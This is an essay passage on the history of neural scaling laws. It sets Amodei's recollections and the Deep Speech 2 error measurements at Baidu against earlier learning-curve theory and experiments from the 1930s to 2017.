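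Two of his remarks make this weaker evidence for Baidu than the viral posts suggest. He told Fridman, "I didn't measure things precisely in those days", and said that he and his colleagues had only an informal sense of the trend, so they had no precise measurements to fit a formula to. He also said that OpenAI's early 2020 paper "first showed it" for language. He may have meant only that his team tested language before it tested images and video later that year. If he meant that nobody had shown it for language before, he overlooked the word and character models in Baidu's 2017 paper.

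He had given much the same account a year earlier, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. His job at Baidu was to build the best speech recognizer he could, with plenty of data and computing power. He thought this made it easier for him to find that scale was the answer than for a postdoc who had to come up with something clever and new. He was "just fiddling with some dials", checking how long a network took to overfit and what happened if he added new data and repeated it less. He saw "very consistent patterns" but assumed they were peculiar to speech. Ilya Sutskever helped change his mind by telling him, shortly before OpenAI began, that the models "just want to learn". Amodei then saw the same thing in robotics and in the video game Dota. He said his view formed gradually between 2014 and 2017.

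Amodei's accounts differ on how regular the pattern was. In *The Making of Dario Amodei*, a Big Technology profile from July 2025, he remembers "very smooth trends". In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a conversation with the investor Anjney Midha, he was asked what had given him confidence in scaling. He named GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and mentioned Baidu only as a past job. The accounts agree well enough about the experiments, but he doesn't give an exponent or an error rate in any of them. He was also looking back nine or ten years, and the many smooth curves he had since seen at OpenAI and Anthropic may have led him to remember the pattern as more regular than it was.

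### About a year at Baidu

Amodei joined Baidu in November 2014 and left in October 2015 or, according to Wang Lu's profile, at the end of that year. He spent ten months at Google, according to Big Technology, and joined OpenAI in 2016. He is not an author of the 2017 paper, which came out about two years after he left Baidu.

The profile gives the impression that he left as the laboratory was collapsing. According to the profile, "meddling from powerbrokers in China" caused an exodus of staff. Ng declined to comment on this. The profile probably conflates several events, because the company did not break up the laboratory until 2017.

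Greg Diamos and Sharan Narang, who stayed at Baidu, co-wrote both the speech work and the 2017 paper. Diamos told Big Technology that scaling was "the most significant discovery I've seen in my life".

### The numbers in Deep Speech 2

Baidu's laboratory had published measurements by the end of 2015. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) described a speech recognition system for English and Mandarin. Other researchers cite the paper under Amodei's name, but it lists its 34 authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who ran which experiment. Amodei had probably left Baidu by the time the paper came out in December.

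The team trained a network of 68 million parameters on random samples of its English recordings, ranging from 120 to about 12,000 hours. It then measured the word error rate, which is roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra words as a share of the words spoken. The last column of the table gives the exponent that a power law would need to join each row's error rate for ordinary speech to the one above it.

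| Hours of speech | Word error, ordinary speech | Word error, noisy speech | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% | |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% | -0.33 |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% | -0.24 |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% | -0.22 |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% | -0.17 |

Amodei and colleagues wrote that the error "decreases with a power law", by about 40% for every tenfold increase in data. They concluded that a speech system would keep improving with more labeled recordings. They had published the central idea of the 2017 paper two years earlier, though for one task.

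The results fit a power law less closely than the sentence suggests. The error on ordinary speech falls by 53% from 120 to 1,200 hours, but by only 39% from 1,200 to 12,000 hours. In a power law, the exponent in the last column would be constant, but here it drops by about half. This is most likely because the network stayed the same size and began to run out of capacity, as the fixed-size translation networks did in the 2017 experiments. When Baidu's researchers later chose a network to suit each amount of speech, they got a steadier exponent of about -0.30, although they measured errors in characters rather than words.

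In a separate test of model size in the 2015 paper, the team used the full English data and widened the layers of one type of recurrent network while keeping its depth the same. The error on ordinary speech was 10.59% with 18 million parameters, 9.06% with 38 million, 8.54% with 70 million and 7.78% with 100 million. The team fitted no formula to these results. A power law drawn through the results for the smallest and largest models has an exponent of about -0.18, but four sizes spanning less than a factor of six can't establish a law.

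The measurements take up two short passages in a long engineering paper, which is mostly about network design and making training fast enough to be practical, rather than about scaling. Training a single model took three to six weeks on one GPU, and the team cut that to three to five days by using 8 or 16 GPUs. That speed made it possible to vary Amodei's settings often enough to notice a pattern.

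### What theorists expected

By 2017, the theory of learning curves was more than twenty years old. The simplest case is estimating how often a bent coin lands heads. The typical error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so a hundred times as many flips cuts the error to a tenth. This is a power law with an exponent of -0.5, and Hestness and colleagues work through a version of it in an appendix.

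Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, derived the exponent for learning machines in general. It depended on the quality of the examples and the kind of machine:

- With error-free examples and only one correct setting of the parameters, the exponent is -1.
- With error-free examples and a whole region of correct settings, it is -2.
- With noisy examples and a machine that always gives the same answer to the same question, it is -0.5.
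- With noisy examples and a machine whose answers involve chance, it is -1, but the error falls towards a constant above zero.

Kabashima and Shinomoto (1992), in *Learning Curves for Error Minimum and Maximum Likelihood Algorithms*, found a different exponent, -2/3, for a method that directly minimizes the number of mistakes. All of these exponents are steeper than any Baidu later measured on its four real tasks.

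Some of the theory included model size as well. *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) proves that, for any noiseless network that sorts inputs into two classes, a measure of error falls in proportion to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, extended this to noisy problems. With p for parameters and m for examples, their formula for the average loss on new examples is

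L = H + p/(2m)

where H is the loss that no amount of data can remove. A model with 1,000 parameters and 50,000 examples would end up 0.01 above that floor. A model with 10,000 parameters would need 500,000 examples to get equally close.

So a formula relating loss, model size and data existed 27 years before OpenAI's, but in it a larger model does worse on the same data. Amari and Murata's simplest case assumes that the model can already represent the truth exactly, so extra parameters only add error. Real language models are far from able to do this, and making them larger lets them capture patterns they would otherwise miss. OpenAI's laws mostly describe this benefit.

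The gap between theory and measurement remained after both companies had published their papers. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) wrote that theoretical understanding was still largely lacking, except for models with a fixed, finite number of dimensions, where the exponent is typically -0.5 or -1. He built a toy model that could produce any exponent.

*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) explains how the data could produce such curves. Suppose a learner masters each situation the first time it comes up. If all situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. If a few are common and a long tail of others are rare, the error falls as a power law, because the learner has to wait longer and longer to meet something new. Amodei gave both podcast hosts a similar guess, that a network learns the most common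 patterns in language first and the rarer ones as it grows.

Novikov also traces power laws of learning back to well before neural networks. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that each doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labor needed per aircraft by the same fraction. Wright's curve has the same mathematical form as Baidu's, although it describes how manufacturing becomes more efficient with experience.

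### Three weeks of training at Bell Labs

The closest early parallel to Baidu's practical aims is *Learning Curves*, a 1993 paper by Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories. They wanted to find out which of many possible networks were worth training fully, without fully training them all. They warned that choosing the design that did best on a small sample could fail because learning curves can cross, so the best design at 10,000 examples may not be the best at 15,000.

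Their solution was to extrapolate each design's whole curve. They assumed that the error on new examples falls towards a floor a, while the error on the training examples rises towards the same floor:

test error = a + b/m^c

training error = a − b/m^c

The sum of the two errors is 2a, a constant, and their difference is 2b/m^c, which plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A researcher can therefore measure both errors at a few moderate sizes, read a, b and c off the two lines, and calculate the error for the full data set.

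The team first tried this on simple classifiers that separated the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using samples of up to 2,560 examples to predict the errors on much larger ones. It then tried LeNet, a well-known network for reading handwritten digits, and a new version with more feature detectors. After 12,000 examples the new version was clearly better, but training it on all 60,000 would take three weeks. Cortes and colleagues predicted from three measurements that its error would be less than half that of the old network. They then did the full training, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

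This was a scaling law that someone paying for a training run could use, 24 years before Baidu's paper. The exponents were between 0.5 and 1, as theory predicted, so it was hard to tell from the digit results how slowly errors would fall on translation or language modeling. The one hint was that harder tasks had smaller exponents. Cortes and colleagues knew of no theory that explained this.

The Bell Labs warning also conflicts with Baidu's finding that different designs had nearly the same slope, since curves with the same slope never cross. The results differ partly because the Bell Labs team fitted a floor for each network, and curves with different floors can easily cross. Baidu's researchers enlarged their networks as the data grew, which kept their curves from reaching that kind of floor.

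### An older name

TIME's statement that OpenAI coined the term "scaling laws" in 2020 is wrong if it means nobody had used the phrase for machine learning before. Barkai, Seung and Sompolinsky used it in the title of a 1993 physics journal paper, *Scaling laws in learning of classification tasks*. They studied a different relation, between the number of examples a learner needs and the difficulty of the task. They asked how many examples it takes to learn to tell clusters of points apart. When the clusters are far apart, doubling the distance between them cuts the number to a quarter under one learning rule and to a sixteenth under another.

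*Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, a mid-1990s paper by Müller, Finke and colleagues, is much closer to the modern meaning. It defined learning curves as "scaling laws" for how well neural networks learn and generalize. The five authors, including Amari, used a parallel supercomputer to test his prediction that the excess error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

In each test, a randomly chosen "teacher" network produced the answers and a "student" of the same design tried to learn them. The largest networks had 256 parameters, and the largest training sets had 32,768 examples. The prediction held when there were enough examples, but with fewer, the error fell faster than predicted. The team expected this faster fall in almost all practical situations, but Baidu found that errors on real data fell far more slowly than predicted. The simulations were an unusually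 easy test because the student always had exactly the right design to copy its teacher. At the end of their paper, Müller and colleagues said they planned to measure scaling laws in "a real practical application".

OpenAI's paper probably did make the phrase standard for large language models.

### A billion words and many images

In 2001 Banko and Brill tried something similar on language. Hestness and colleagues report that the task was to choose the right word from a set that people easily confuse, such as "then" and "than", after training on portions of a billion-word collection, and that the average error appeared to follow a power law. OpenAI later credited Banko and Brill's paper and one other with finding power laws between performance and the amount of data.

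Banko and Brill also measured the size of their models, and called its growth "log-linear". Hestness and colleagues reinterpreted this growth as a power law with an exponent of about 0.72, close to the 0.69 they measured for their own word models. Of the earlier studies Hestness and colleagues reviewed, this one was the closest to their own method, because it tracked both error and model size as the data grew. But it covered one narrow task, and the models they re-analyzed were simple classifiers, one of which worked largely by storing its training examples.

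Sun and colleagues came close with images in 2017, but they reported that accuracy rose logarithmically with the amount of data, not that error fell as a power law. Hestness and colleagues called that conclusion curious. Each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy on a logarithmic curve, whereas under a power law it removes the same share of the remaining errors.

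A logarithmic curve in accuracy and a power law in error are hard to tell apart over a short range, though the logarithmic curve can't continue forever because it would eventually pass 100%. Suppose a system starts at 50% accuracy and the first tenfold increase in training data takes it to 55%. After two more tenfold increases, the logarithmic curve reaches 65% and the power law about 63.6%. Sun and colleagues could therefore have had much the same evidence as Baidu and fitted a different curve to it.

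### Turning the dials together

In 2015, the speech team had varied the amount of data and the size of the network separately, keeping the other fixed each time. Those results couldn't show how large a network should be for 1,200 hours of speech, or whether the error would have kept falling steadily if the network had grown with the data. The 2017 experiments could show this because they varied data and network size together.

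The range of tasks mattered as much. Someone who saw a straight line in speech or handwritten digits could not know whether it would appear elsewhere, and Amodei had at first assumed that it wouldn't. The theory was general but predicted the wrong exponents for real problems, and the experiments measured realistic exponents for only one problem at a time. Hestness and colleagues wrote that earlier researchers had not established that power laws should appear across most areas of deep learning.
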